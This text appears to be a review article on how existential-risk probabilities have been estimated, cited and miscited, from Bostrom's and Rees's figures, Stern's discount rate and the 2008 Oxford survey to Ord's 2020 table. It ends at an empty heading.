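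Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, offered the "subjective opinion" that setting the probability of an existential disaster "lower than 25% would be misguided". Bostrom gave no period for this figure. It covers more than extinction, since Bostrom also counted a permanent halt to technological development and the shutdown of a computer simulation, if people live in one. Bostrom described how to calculate the total by giving every possible disaster a probability and adding them up, but published only a rough ranking of the dangers, so readers can't check the 25%. Bostrom thought that even 1% would merit very serious attention, however, so little in the essay depends on the higher figure.

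The astronomer Martin Rees wrote in *Our Final Century* (2003) that the odds were "no better than fifty-fifty" that "our present civilization on Earth" would survive to the end of the century. This isn't an estimate of extinction, because people could outlive their civilisation, but the book's subtitle, *Will the Human Race Survive the 21st Century?*, makes it easy to read as one. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, counted Rees among scholars who think humanity has "about a 50% chance of going extinct". Their version changes the event, drops the date and turns a limit ("no better than") into a point estimate. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), correctly describes the figure as a 50% chance of civilisational collapse this century, but still lists it among high estimates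 of existential risk.

Bostrom's 2006 essay listed Leslie's and Rees's estimates alongside his own 25%. It also cited the judge Richard Posner, who gave no number but thought the risk "greater than is commonly supposed". The three numerical estimates measure different things, although listing them together makes them look like agreement among independent thinkers. Leslie's is for extinction over 500 years, Rees's is for the end of civilisation within a century, and Bostrom's is for existential disaster at any time. Bostrom also noted that people who think the risk is large may be more likely to publish books about it.

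### Stern's discount rate

The economist Nicholas Stern needed an extinction rate to set the discount rate in the Stern Review (2006), which compared the cost of cutting emissions now with the harm that climate change would do later. A discount rate is the rate at which future benefits lose weight in such a comparison. Many economists give future people's welfare less weight simply because it lies in the future. Stern rejected this on ethical grounds and gave later generations less weight only because they might never exist.

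With an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, welfare a century from now counts for 90.5% as much as welfare today. Later writers quote the remaining 9.5% as the "risk of extinction". In one reconstruction of the review's model, raising the annual rate from 0.1% to 1% cut the estimated average damage from climate change from 4.0% of consumption to 1.3%.

Simon Beard explained the choice of 0.1% in *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?*, a 2018 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. He says that Stern wanted the highest ethically defensible discount rate, because a case for climate action that holds at a high rate is harder to dismiss, and that 0.1% was the highest extinction risk readers wouldn't find alarmist. Beard compares it with the British death rate of about 0.8% a year. Taken literally, Stern's rate would mean that extinction accounts for more than a tenth of expected deaths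 in the near future. The rate covers extinction from any cause, not just climate change.

Beard is interpreting Stern's motives, but Stern's figure would be a strange forecast whatever the motives were. Another participant in the discussion noted that a constant risk of 0.1% a year gives civilisation less than a 1-in-20,000 chance of lasting another 10,000 years, when farming is already about that old. Aird leaves the figure out of the database because Stern didn't mean it as an estimate.

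Other writers treated Stern's rate as an estimate of extinction risk. In 2016 the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation, published a report on global catastrophic risks by five researchers, including Snyder-Beattie. They used the rate to suggest that a typical person is more than five times as likely to die in an extinction event as in a car crash. *The Atlantic* repeated the comparison in a news story that it later corrected. The arithmetic is correct, since road crashes kill about 1.25 million people a year, or 0.017% of the world's population, and Stern's 0.1% is between five and six times that. But the comparison makes the two rates look like the same kind of number, when the crash rate comes from counting deaths and the extinction rate comes from Stern's choice of a discount rate.

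### The questionnaire at Oxford

In July 2008 researchers met in Oxford for a four-day conference on global catastrophic risk. Sandberg and Bostrom, of the university's Future of Humanity Institute, report that an "informal survey" went round the participants, asking for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. The five-page report gives these medians:

| Cause of death | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
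|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All acts of nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
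| Any cause | – | – | 19% |

The columns show that participants thought about each danger differently. They gave AI a 5% chance of killing a billion people and the same chance of killing everyone, as if they expected a superintelligence that killed a billion people to go on to kill the rest. They thought a natural pandemic was a hundred times as likely to kill a billion people as to cause extinction.

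Sandberg and Bostrom tell readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They mention the availability heuristic (judging an event's probability by how easily examples come to mind) and unpacking bias (giving a danger more probability once it is split into parts). They don't state how many people answered or what the participants worked on. People who attend a conference on global catastrophes have probably thought about them more than most academics, and are probably also more worried.

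Sandberg and Bostrom also left blank answers out of the medians, although they suspected that some blanks meant zero. Counting those blanks as zeros could lower the medians a lot. Suppose eleven people receive a question. Seven answer 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10% and 20%, and four leave it blank because they consider the disaster impossible. The median of the seven answers is 5%, but it falls to 1% if the four blanks count as zeros. An appendix plots the individual answers as grey dots, which show how widely the answers vary but not who skipped a question or why.

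The total of 19% is also higher than the separate risks can explain. If the dangers are independent, humanity survives the century only by surviving each of them, so the combined risk is

1 − (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.98 × 0.995 × 0.9995 × 0.9997) = 15.6%.

This calculation leaves out nuclear war because the figure for all wars already includes it. Counting nuclear war twice gives 16.4%. Adding all eight figures, which assumes that no two disasters could happen together, still gives only 17.6%.

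Causes missing from the list probably explain part of the gap. Participants could add their own, and suggested a totalitarian world government, climate disasters, asteroids, physics experiments and contamination brought back by space probes, among others. A risk of about 4% from all such causes would raise the total from 15.6% to 19%. Even with a complete list, the medians for separate dangers needn't add up to the median for the total.

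Other categories overlap too. The participants' median for extinction through nanotechnology weapons (5%) was higher than their median for extinction through all wars (4%), so either many of them imagined those weapons being used outside war or they didn't compare the two answers. Beard describes a harder case, in which a pandemic causes a nuclear-armed state to collapse, leaving its weapons insecure. If everyone then dies, one person might count the deaths under the pandemic, another under nuclear war, and a third under both. The questionnaire had no rule for this, and later analysts can't separate the answers.

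### From the questionnaire to "typical" estimates

These problems matter because the survey has been treated as more than a conference exercise. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) wrote that estimates of 10–20% for total existential risk this century "are fairly typical among those who have examined the issue". The supporting note cites two figures, the survey's 19% and Stern's 9.5%, which are near the two ends of that range. The first came from a poll that Bostrom had helped to run, and the second from a discounting assumption. Both figures are for extinction, but the sentence is about existential risk, which is a broader category. Bostrom did add warnings, though they are much harder to quote than "fairly typical": such estimates rely heavily on subjective judgment, the poll's respondents might not represent experts more widely, and the most reasonable figure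 could be substantially higher or lower.

By 2018 the press had cited the Oxford survey. Liv Boeree, a science writer and former professional poker player, used it in *Vox* to give a "5 to 19 percent chance of complete human extinction" by the end of the century. The person who opened the forum discussion couldn't tell where the 5% came from. The survey gives a 5% chance of extinction from AI and another 5% from nanotechnology weapons, while the 19% covers all causes. If Boeree took the 5% from there, the lower end of her range is the risk from a single cause, not a lower estimate of the total risk.

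The same person had been telling people that the risk was "~10% or 5–19%", and listed four sources: the survey, the Stern Review, the *Vox* article and the Global Challenges Foundation's report. The last two relied on the first two, so all four were based on one questionnaire and one modelling assumption. The person admitted that if anyone asked for evidence, the best available would be an informal survey from a conference. Another participant said they were "thoroughly shocked" that knowledgeable people had such high estimates.

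Even specialists made errors when cataloguing the figures. According to Aird, Beard and colleagues wrote in the appendix to their review that the survey gave no time frame for the separate dangers. Aird thought this was a mistake, and the survey report's opening sentence does give a time frame of before 2100.

Aird's own spreadsheet converts eight estimates of total risk to a common period of a century and averages them, which gives 18.2%, close to the survey's 19%. But one of the eight is Rees's figure for civilisation, which is counted as 51% and accounts for more than a third of the average. Without it, the mean is 13.5%. Aird also warns that the estimates are unlikely to be very independent, because many of the people who made them had probably seen one another's numbers.

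The philosophy paper *High risk, low reward*, by Thorstad, also cites the survey's 19%, together with Rees and the philosopher Toby Ord's later figure of one in six, to show that many people think the risk is very high. Thorstad calls this view "existential risk pessimism", sets the risk at 20% a century "for concreteness", and asks what would follow if that were true. In the simplest model, every century of human life is worth the same amount *v*, the risk of extinction in each century is *r*, and the expected value of the future is *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. At 20% the future is worth only four centuries like this one, while at 0.1% it is worth 999. People who think the risk is very high should therefore expect the future to be worth less, unless they expect the danger to pass. The argument doesn't depend on the survey's accuracy, because it uses the survey only to show what some people believe,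 and the survey does that reasonably well.

### A price for a year of life

Millett and Snyder-Beattie needed the survey to be accurate, or at least roughly so. They wanted to know whether spending against the worst biological threats is good value, and calculated the cost of each year of life saved as

*C*/(*N* × *L* × *R*),

where *C* is the cost of a programme, *N* is the number of disasters expected in a century without it, *L* is the number of life-years lost in each disaster, and *R* is the fraction of the risk that the programme removes.

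Their programme would cost about $250 billion to bring human and animal health systems worldwide up to international standards and keep them there for a century. The World Bank estimated that such standards would prevent at least 20% of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that the programme would reduce the risk of extinction by only 1%, because anyone who built a pathogen to kill everybody would probably design it to overcome medicine. For *L*, they assumed that without extinction, Earth would have a population of ten billion for 1.6 million years, about as long as *Homo erectus* lasted, which gives roughly 10^16 life-years.

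That leaves *N*, the risk itself. With no past extinctions to count, they estimated it in three ways.

Model 1 uses the Oxford survey's medians, 0.05% for a natural pandemic and 2% for an engineered one, as the lower and upper ends of a range. Millett and Snyder-Beattie called the survey answers "highly subjective and unreliable", but saw an advantage in having a direct measure of the chance of extinction from bioweapons. The survey doesn't measure exactly that, because a natural pandemic doesn't involve a bioweapon and an engineered one could start with an accidental escape. The two medians also estimate different risks, so someone who accepted both would add them to get 2.05% instead of treating them as low and high estimates of one risk.

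Model 2 starts from a 2015 risk assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. The assessment put the annual chance that an American laboratory accident with enhanced influenza viruses would start a global pandemic at between 0.002% and 0.1%. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplied it by four because they assumed that a quarter of such research takes place in the United States. They added their own assumption, which they call "somewhat arbitrary", that one in 10,000 of these pandemics would lead to an existential catastrophe. This gives an annual risk of existential catastrophe between 1.6 × 10^−8 and 8 × 10^−7. Thorstad (2023) points out in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* that the government-commissioned assessment did not discuss existential risk and that the largest death toll it modelled was 80 million.

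Model 3 extends a statistical curve, much as titotal did for terrorism. On the curve for chemical and biological attacks, the chance that an attack kills more than *x* people falls in proportion to *x*^−0.5, so the chance that it kills more than five billion is 0.000014. Assuming one attack a year, and extinction in a tenth of attacks that large, the annual risk is 1.4 × 10^−6. A similar calculation for war, with one new war every two years and bioweapons responsible for a tenth of the largest ones, gives 5 × 10^−7. Here too, the two ends of the range in the results are separate risks that could be added together.

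| Source of *N* | Extinctions expected per century | Cost per life-year | Cost with a 5% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, Oxford survey | 0.0005 to 0.02 | $0.125 to $5 | $1,300 to $52,000 |
| Model 2, laboratory research | 0.0000016 to 0.00008 | $31 to $1,600 | $330,000 to $16 million |
| Model 3, extended curves | 0.00005 to 0.00014 | $18 to $50 | $190,000 to $500,000 |

If all future generations count equally, the programme looks cheap under every model, mainly because the number of future lives is so large. The choice of risk estimate therefore hardly matters. On the same assumptions, preventing an ordinary biological disaster with 10,000 to 100,000 deaths costs between $250,000 and $2.5 million per life-year.

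The choice of model matters much more to a government that discounts the future. Rich countries typically consider anything under $100,000 for a year of healthy life reasonable. At a 5% discount rate, the programme meets that threshold only under Model 1. At 1%, it still fails under Models 2 and 3, though only narrowly at the cheaper end of Model 3's range. Millett and Snyder-Beattie acknowledge that ordinary healthcare would be the better purchase under these two more conservative models. Their claim that the programme competes with healthcare even for people who care mainly about the near future therefore rests on the survey behind Model 1, whose lowest figure is more than three times the highest from the other models.

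Aird's database later misreported one of the paper's own estimates, giving the annual risk from a pandemic as between 1.6 × 10^−8 and 8 × 10^−5. The lower figure is Model 2's annual minimum, but the upper figure is its maximum for a century, so the top of the range is a hundred times too high. Aird suggests that the entry may refer to natural pandemics, but Model 2 is about laboratories. The database marks the paper as one that Aird had not properly read.

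### Thorstad's recalculation

Thorstad accepts nearly all of the paper's inputs, including those from the survey, but objects to how Millett and Snyder-Beattie use them. The main objection is that they ignore background risk, the risk of extinction from all other causes. People whom the programme saves from a pandemic, and all their descendants, could still die in a nuclear war. If the total risk is 20% a century, humanity has about an 11% chance of surviving ten centuries and almost no chance of lasting 1.6 million years.

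To include this, let *r* be the total risk in each century and *b* the biological part of it. Ten billion people live 10^12 life-years in a century. Cutting the biological risk by 1% in every century lowers the total from *r* to *r* − 0.01*b*, which adds

10^12 × 0.01*b*/[*r*(*r* − 0.01*b*)]

expected life-years. With *r* at 20% and *b* at the survey's 2%, this comes to five billion life-years, and dividing $250 billion by that gives $50 each. Millett and Snyder-Beattie had 12.5 cents.

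The second objection is that a programme today can't plausibly cut the risk in every future century. If it cuts biological risk by 1% in this century only, it adds 10^12 × 0.01*b*/*r* life-years, and the price rises from $50 to $250. The table gives both recalculations for a total risk of 20% a century.

| Source of *N* | Original | With background risk | Effect in this century only |
|---|---|---|---|
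| Model 1, Oxford survey | $0.125 to $5 | $50 to $2,000 | $250 to $10,000 |
| Model 2, laboratory research | $31 to $1,600 | $12,500 to $625,000 | $62,500 to $3.1 million |
| Model 3, extended curves | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 | $36,000 to $100,000 |

The upper figures for the survey are higher than the $200 and $1,000 Thorstad printed, because Thorstad's tables give the survey's lower bound as 0.005 where the original paper has 0.0005. Correcting the slip makes the objection stronger. Thorstad estimates that the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100, and the programme costs more than that almost everywhere in the last two columns. It does far better with a total risk of 1% a century, where the survey's figures come to between 25 cents and $5 if the programme works in every century.

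Thorstad also objects to multiplying separate estimates of the risk and of the size of the future, because dangerous futures are short. Suppose it is equally likely that the biological risk is 0.01% and the future holds 10^16 life-years, or that the risk is 4% and the future holds 10^12. Multiplying the average risk by the average future gives an expected loss nearly 200 times as large as averaging the losses in the two cases. Thorstad goes too far in saying that multiplying the averages is valid only if the product never varies, since it is also valid if the quantities are independent. But independence is implausible here, so the criticism holds.

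The assumed population may also be too large. Thorstad cites a projection by the demographers Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman and only twenty to thirty billion more people are ever born. They would live a few trillion life-years in total, thousands of times fewer than the assumed 10^16. Families with many children or new technology might reverse the decline, and a projection over centuries is hardly more reliable than an extinction estimate. Still, ten billion people for over a million years is a strong assumption to make without discussion.

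In *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective*, the economists Alexandrie and Eden accept that preventing extinction might be worth everything its supporters claim, but argue that preventing some lesser catastrophes could be worth just as much. A war or famine that permanently lowers the population also removes people from every later generation. Millett and Snyder-Beattie count fifty years of life for each person killed in a smaller disaster and nothing for their descendants, while for extinction they count every descendant for over a million years. This choice explains part of the huge difference in cost per year of life saved.

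Defenders of the original calculation reply mainly to the point about background risk. Thorstad's figures depend on a 20% risk recurring every century for ever, which is at least as contentious as assuming that humanity will last as long as a typical species. Uncertainty about future risk also favours a long expected future. A 1-in-400 chance of surviving for 500 million years adds 1.25 million years to the average, even if humanity dies out almost at once in the other 399 cases. The arithmetic is correct, but nearly all the programme's value then comes from one unlikely outcome, and some people reasonably hesitate to spend $250 billion on that basis.

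There are also reasons to think the risk will fall. The critique *Extinction risk and longtermism* includes the argument that superintelligent AI is a one-time danger rather than one that recurs each century. Either nobody ever builds it, or somebody does and humanity survives the transition or doesn't. A benign superintelligence might then remove the other dangers too. Thorstad uses the term "time of perils hypothesis" for the general idea that risk is high now but will drop to a very low level if humanity gets through the next few centuries. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad agrees that this hypothesis is the best way to reconcile a high present risk with an enormously valuable future, but finds little support for it, since the risk would have to become extremely low and stay there.

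The Oxford survey can't settle that dispute, although both sides' figures draw on it. Millett and Snyder-Beattie took their highest estimate of biological risk from its results for engineered pandemics, and Thorstad cites its total in support of a background risk of about 20%. But the participants estimated total risk only for the years before 2100. Two of the three risks they rated highest, AI and nanotechnology weapons, involved technologies that nobody had yet built, and the participants may well have thought that humanity would have to survive these dangers only once.

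## Audits of the evidence and Toby Ord's estimates, 2018 to 2024

By 2018 the literature contained dozens of extinction figures, and readers often could not easily find out how they had been produced. In *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, a working paper from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), Rowe and Beard (2018) gathered published probabilities for nuclear war, pandemics, AI and other dangers, and noted the method behind each. They then wrote a longer review with James Fox (Beard et al.), which covers 67 claims about 13 kinds of hazard. In 45% of its sources, the probability rested at least partly on opinion, with no direct reference to data, a model or an analytical argument.

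People publish such probabilities for different reasons. A government weighing a programme's costs against its benefits needs an accurate forecast, while a funder choosing between two dangers only needs to know which is more likely. Scholars and campaigners who want to coordinate their work may need only a figure they can all accept, and Rowe and Beard think Stern chose his extinction rate for that purpose. An estimate that suits one purpose can be useless for another, so Rowe and Beard ask authors to state what their estimates are for.

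The 2020 review rates ten methods on four criteria: rigour (how well a method uses the limited evidence), uncertainty (how well it handles doubt and bias), utility (how much its results help people set policy), and accessibility (how easily a small research group can apply it).

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Utility | Accessibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophical arguments, such as Gott's | Very low | Very low | Very low | High |
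| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | Low | High |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Adapted large-scale models | High | High | High | Very low |
| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | Low | High |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Low | Medium |
| Weighted opinion surveys | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
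| Structured panels, such as Delphi | High/medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Low | Medium |

A fault tree works backwards from a disaster through the combinations of failures that could cause it. A Bayesian network does the same but can also represent failures that make one another more likely. The large-scale models include those that climate scientists and astronomers built for other purposes.

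These ratings are opinions too, and they changed between versions. In the 2018 working paper, extrapolation from past data scored high for rigour, and one person's opinion scored high for handling uncertainty. Two years later, those ratings had fallen to low and very low. Changes to the definitions of the criteria explain part of the shift, but the table is better read as a list of each method's weaknesses than as a measurement.

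### Two estimates of a laboratory pandemic

Even a clear method can give very different answers. The two influenza analyses both multiplied the chance that a laboratory worker catches a virus by the chance that the infection then spreads, but their results differed by over seven orders of magnitude. Rowe and Beard set out the calculations in their appendix.

Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby used accident records to estimate the risk of a laboratory infection causing a pandemic. Laboratories at the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases had reported three accidental infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about 317 full-time working years, which is roughly a 1% chance of infection per worker per year. Lipsitch and Inglesby put the chance that an infection would spread widely at 5% to 60%, so the risk of a pandemic was 0.05% to 0.6% per worker per year.

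The virologist Ron Fouchier objected that these records did not account for the precautions in the laboratories that did the research. He put the chance of an infection below 1 in 10 million per worker per year, and the chance of onward transmission between 2.5 and 30 in a million. The product is at most 3 × 10^−12 per worker per year. Fouchier concluded that such an event would happen far less often than once in 33 billion years.

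The two results differ by eight to ten orders of magnitude per worker per year. The two analyses' ranges are also far apart, so at least one analysis badly understates the uncertainty. Fouchier's estimate is harder to believe. It requires laboratories about 100,000 times as safe as those in the accident records, and part of that improvement is assumed. Fouchier wrote that the size of one safety gain was unknown, then assumed it was at least tenfold. He also multiplied the effects of several precautions, which assumes that they fail independently, but a careless worker or a badly run laboratory could defeat several at once. Lipsitch and Inglesby's figure could still be much too high, because their records end in 2003 and cover other kinds of work.

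### Figures that outlive better ones

Beard and colleagues found that existential risk researchers often repeat figures from poor applications of a method when more robust estimates exist. They don't count how often this happens, so the finding rests on their reading of the literature. They note, for example, that writers in the field widely cite R. W. Decker's 1990 estimate of how often supervolcanoes erupt, although volcanologists often consider it pessimistic and most other estimates are lower.

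Another volcanic estimate was later cited without its range. In 2008 Bethan Harris gave a 1% chance of a supereruption in the next 460 to 7,200 years, or an annual chance of between 1.4 and 22 in a million. Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel, who compared estimation methods in 2013, cited Harris for an annual chance of 20 in a million, near the top of that range. Rowe and Beard found the same probabilities in a 2004 paper by Ben Mason and colleagues, which Harris had not explicitly credited as their source.

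Several works cite "The Fermi Paradox: Three Models", a 2006 working paper by Robert Pisani of the statistics department at the University of California, Berkeley, for an estimate of existential risk. The estimate is based on the Great Filter, the idea that humanity sees no alien civilisations because something usually destroys them or stops them from arising. Pisani never published the paper, and Beard and colleagues report that no version is available online. Readers therefore can't check Pisani's assumptions or confirm that the paper contains the estimate.

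The review has a similar weakness. One of its sources on nuclear war is an unpublished forecast by the Good Judgment Project, the research programme that first identified superforecasters. Beard and colleagues cite it through a remark by the researcher Carl Shulman in the 2018 forum discussion where Beard explained Stern's figure.

Estimates can also share an ancestor that their readers don't notice. In 2008 Martin Hellman counted three events in 50 years that might have led to a crisis like the one over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. One of the three was that crisis itself. Hellman put the chance that such a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon at 10% to 50%, and the chance of full-scale war after that at 10% to 50% again. The annual risk is then between

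0.06 × 1/3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02% and 0.06 × 1/3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5%.

Hellman left out the Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Yom Kippur War of 1973, apparently to avoid looking alarmist. In 2013 Anthony Barrett and colleagues used the frequency of crises from Hellman's count in a fault tree of accidental war between the United States and Russia, and got a 90% range of 0.001% to 7% a year. David Denkenberger then combined their work with a survey about the consequences of a nuclear war. He sent the survey to 31 researchers and got seven answers, including his own. He estimated that the risk of nuclear war reduces humanity's long-term potential by about 0.29% a year. Anders Sandberg adapted Denkenberger's model and got 0.051%. These results build on one another, which a reader who sees them side by side could easily miss.

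Later estimates drew on the 2008 Oxford survey in the same way. In 2015 Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong published "best current" estimates of 12 risks for the Global Challenges Foundation. Their most severe category, "infinite impact", covers human extinction and a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. For AI they gave 0 to 10% over a century, and their listed sources were the Oxford survey and a blog post with its comments. The survey is also among their sources for nanotechnology and synthetic biology, and it is the only source for their 0.1% risk from unknown dangers. Pamlin and Armstrong also held two expert workshops, so their report contains more than the survey, but it is not an independent check on the survey's results.

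Authors could fix much of this by showing their reasoning and stating their uncertainty, which Beard and colleagues note would take little extra work. They think authors often hold back for fear that admitting doubt will make them look less credible and that showing each step will give critics something to attack. They recommend following the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reports how likely an outcome is and, separately, how confident its authors are in that judgment. An asteroid estimate and an AI estimate could then have the same probability but very different levels of confidence.

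### Baum's reply

Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), published a friendly reply to Beard and colleagues in 2020 and summarised it in GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*. He mainly argues that a probability of catastrophe means little until the analyst defines how bad an event must be to count. The analyst then needs both the chance of the event and the chance that its effects pass that threshold. Beard and colleagues set the threshold at the collapse of civilisation, but most of the studies they reviewed estimate only the chance of the event.

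One of the pandemic figures in Rowe and Beard's appendix is 4% a year, based on about ten influenza pandemics in the past 250 years. None of the ten destroyed civilisation, so the figure is almost no help in estimating existential risk until someone also estimates how a much worse pandemic would unfold. That second estimate is harder, and it requires research on what happens to food, government and trade after a disaster.

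Baum also saw a pattern in the ratings: the methods that give better results are harder to use. The table mostly supports this, although weighted surveys are an exception, since they score poorly on everything. Finally, Baum argues that a number is worth estimating only when it could change a decision. If a precaution has no drawbacks, people should take it whether the risk is 1% or 0.001%. Decision-makers also often learn more from the analysis than from the final number.

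Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accepted that there is a trade-off between rigour and ease of use, but replied that the field was so young that it could easily improve on both. That seems right for the problems they had found, since citing a range instead of only its upper end takes no special skill. They also pointed out that "existential catastrophe" can be a value judgment as well as a description, which makes Baum's threshold harder to set.

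### Aird's database

The review's appendix soon became a source itself. According to CSER's *Key concepts*, Michael Aird built the database of existential risk estimates by combining the studies in the review with figures from elsewhere. Aird says in his introductory post, *Database of existential risk estimates*, that many of the entries come from the appendix. The database helps readers who might otherwise see only one estimate, but it also puts another step between them and the original sources.

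Aird is unusually open about which sources he had properly read, and marks this for each entry. He had not properly read the sources for seven of the 12 total-risk entries, and all seven were in the review's appendix. *Some additional thoughts on existential and extinction risk* records that the database was later used in work on how heavily philanthropists should discount future giving.

Errors can enter at each step. Aird spotted that the appendix gave the wrong time frame for the Oxford survey. Rowe and Beard's working paper correctly gives "before 2100" for the AI figure, so the mistake seems to have been made between that paper and the published appendix. Aird also noticed that the review seemed to treat an estimate by Fergus Simpson as a risk of extinction. Simpson estimated a "global catastrophic risk" of 0.2% a year, which the review reports as a 20% chance that humanity won't survive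 the century.

The database also contains errors. It gives Pamlin and Armstrong's estimate for synthetic biology as 0.0001%, but Rowe and Beard quote it as 0.01%. The smaller figure is the estimate for an ordinary pandemic, which appears in the row above, so somebody probably copied the wrong line. If so, the entry is a hundred times too low.

### Ord's table

In 2020 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord published *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk whose estimates soon became some of the most quoted in the field. Ord gave the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years, and the main entries are these:

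| Danger | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with humanity's) | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen dangers from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Other dangers from human activity, including nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
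| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| All causes | 1 in 6 |

If the dangers are independent, the separate entries combine to 17.8%, close enough to one in six (16.7%) given the rounding. AI makes up more than half of the total, and the other entries combine to 8.6%.

Ord's estimates cover existential catastrophe, not extinction alone. They also assume that people will take the dangers more seriously as those dangers grow. Ord would have given substantially higher figures if he had expected concern and spending to stay the same. Beard and colleagues, by contrast, generally read estimates as assuming that people go on reducing risk about as much as they do now. An economist who treats Ord's one in six as the risk without further action, then subtracts the benefit of a new safety programme, may therefore count some of the same precautions twice.

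Ord describes the numbers as his own judgments after weighing the evidence. For AI, he started from the expert view, drawn largely from surveys, that machines have about a one in two chance of outperforming people at nearly every task within the century. His final figure of one in ten implies about a one in five chance of catastrophe if such machines arrive. This one in five chance is Ord's own estimate, and it is four times the 5% that the median machine-learning researcher in a 2017 survey gave to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome from such machines.

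Ord told readers not to take the numbers as precise or completely objective, because he meant them to show "the right order of magnitude". If that means each entry could be about three times too high or too low, the total could be anywhere from 6% to 47%. Even with errors of that size, the large differences in the table would remain, and AI would still be far more dangerous than an asteroid. But a calculation that depends on the total being one in six rather than one in twelve would be unreliable.

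Ord also estimated in the book that humanity has about an even chance of avoiding every existential catastrophe and eventually achieving something close to the best future open to it. If the risk stayed at one in six a century, the chance of survival would be below 50% after four centuries. Ord must therefore expect the risk to fall steeply if humanity gets through the next few generations.

### One person among the surveys

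On the review's scale, one person's opinion scores low to medium for rigour and very low for handling uncertainty. Ord did better than a bare guess, because he split the total risk into separate dangers and wrote chapters of argument about them. A reader who disagrees with one estimate can change it and recalculate the total. But he gave no ranges, and nobody else can repeat the step from his arguments to his numbers.

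Writers nevertheless put Ord's one in six beside the results of surveys. The format of the sources encourages this. In Aird's database, Ord's 17% and the Oxford survey's 19% are the first two entries under total risk, each with one row. One version of the spreadsheet gives the survey ten times Ord's quality weight, but the average at the bottom is unweighted. The two numbers also seem to confirm each other, although the survey asked about extinction before 2100 and Ord estimated the chance of existential catastrophe within a hundred years. They are probably not independent either, since Ord worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, which had run the survey.

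Ord's estimate of one in six may have spread partly because it was easy to remember and came from one well-known author instead of a group. Ord compared it to the chance of losing at Russian roulette. Official documents and cost models later also used the figure.

Some later writers have included Ord's qualifications when citing his estimate. In about three sentences, *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review of possible causes, correctly describes the estimate as one of existential catastrophe, gives the period it covers, and repeats that it rests on subjective judgments and that Ord meant only the order of magnitude.

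### Disputes over particular entries

James Fodor made the most direct challenge to Ord's numbers in a 2020 critical review of *The Precipice*. He put the risk from unaligned AI over the next hundred years at 0.05%, 200 times lower than Ord's figure, and the risk of extinction from engineered pandemics at 0.0002%, more than 16,000 times lower. The pandemic figures aren't strictly comparable, because Fodor counted only extinction. His AI figure covers only one route to disaster and leaves out misuse and conflict between powerful systems.

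These differences in definition may explain some of the gap, but hardly a factor of thousands. Fodor therefore disputes Ord's only claim for the table, that its orders of magnitude are right. But he also wrote that nobody has enough information for sensible estimates, and that he gave numbers mainly to show how far he disagreed with Ord. The AI researcher Rohin Shah criticised some of Fodor's inputs and gave much higher estimates, and Will Bradshaw questioned the pandemic inputs.

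People close to Ord's circle disagreed almost as widely. The philosopher William MacAskill, a colleague at Oxford, put total existential risk in the 21st century at 1%. For AI alone, Shah gave about 5% for one kind of catastrophe, and Buck Shlegeris gave 50%. Paul Christiano estimated that the failure to align AI reduces the expected value of the future by about 10%, the same number as Ord's, but added, "I made up 10%, it's kind of a random number." He also said he would give different numbers if asked again, so the apparent match is weak support for Ord's figure.

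Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 for climate change covers only the risk that it directly causes an existential catastrophe. In an interview, he guessed that removing climate change from the next century would lower total risk by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, because governments would have fewer reasons for conflict and people could work on other dangers. A ranking based only on his table would therefore leave out the indirect effect of climate change, which could be up to ten times the direct one.

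In a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord reassessed four of the largest risks. He did not produce a new table of estimates, so the one-in-six figure still reflects his judgment in 2020. The outlook for climate change had improved, because the most extreme emissions now looked less likely and scientists had narrowed the range of warming they expected from a given amount of carbon dioxide. The outlook for nuclear war had worsened after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and with the prospect of a new arms race. For pandemics and AI, Ord described changes in both directions. For instance, AI systems trained on human language had overtaken the game-playing agents that had shaped earlier worries, while companies had begun to race one another.

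### Cremer and Kemp's objection

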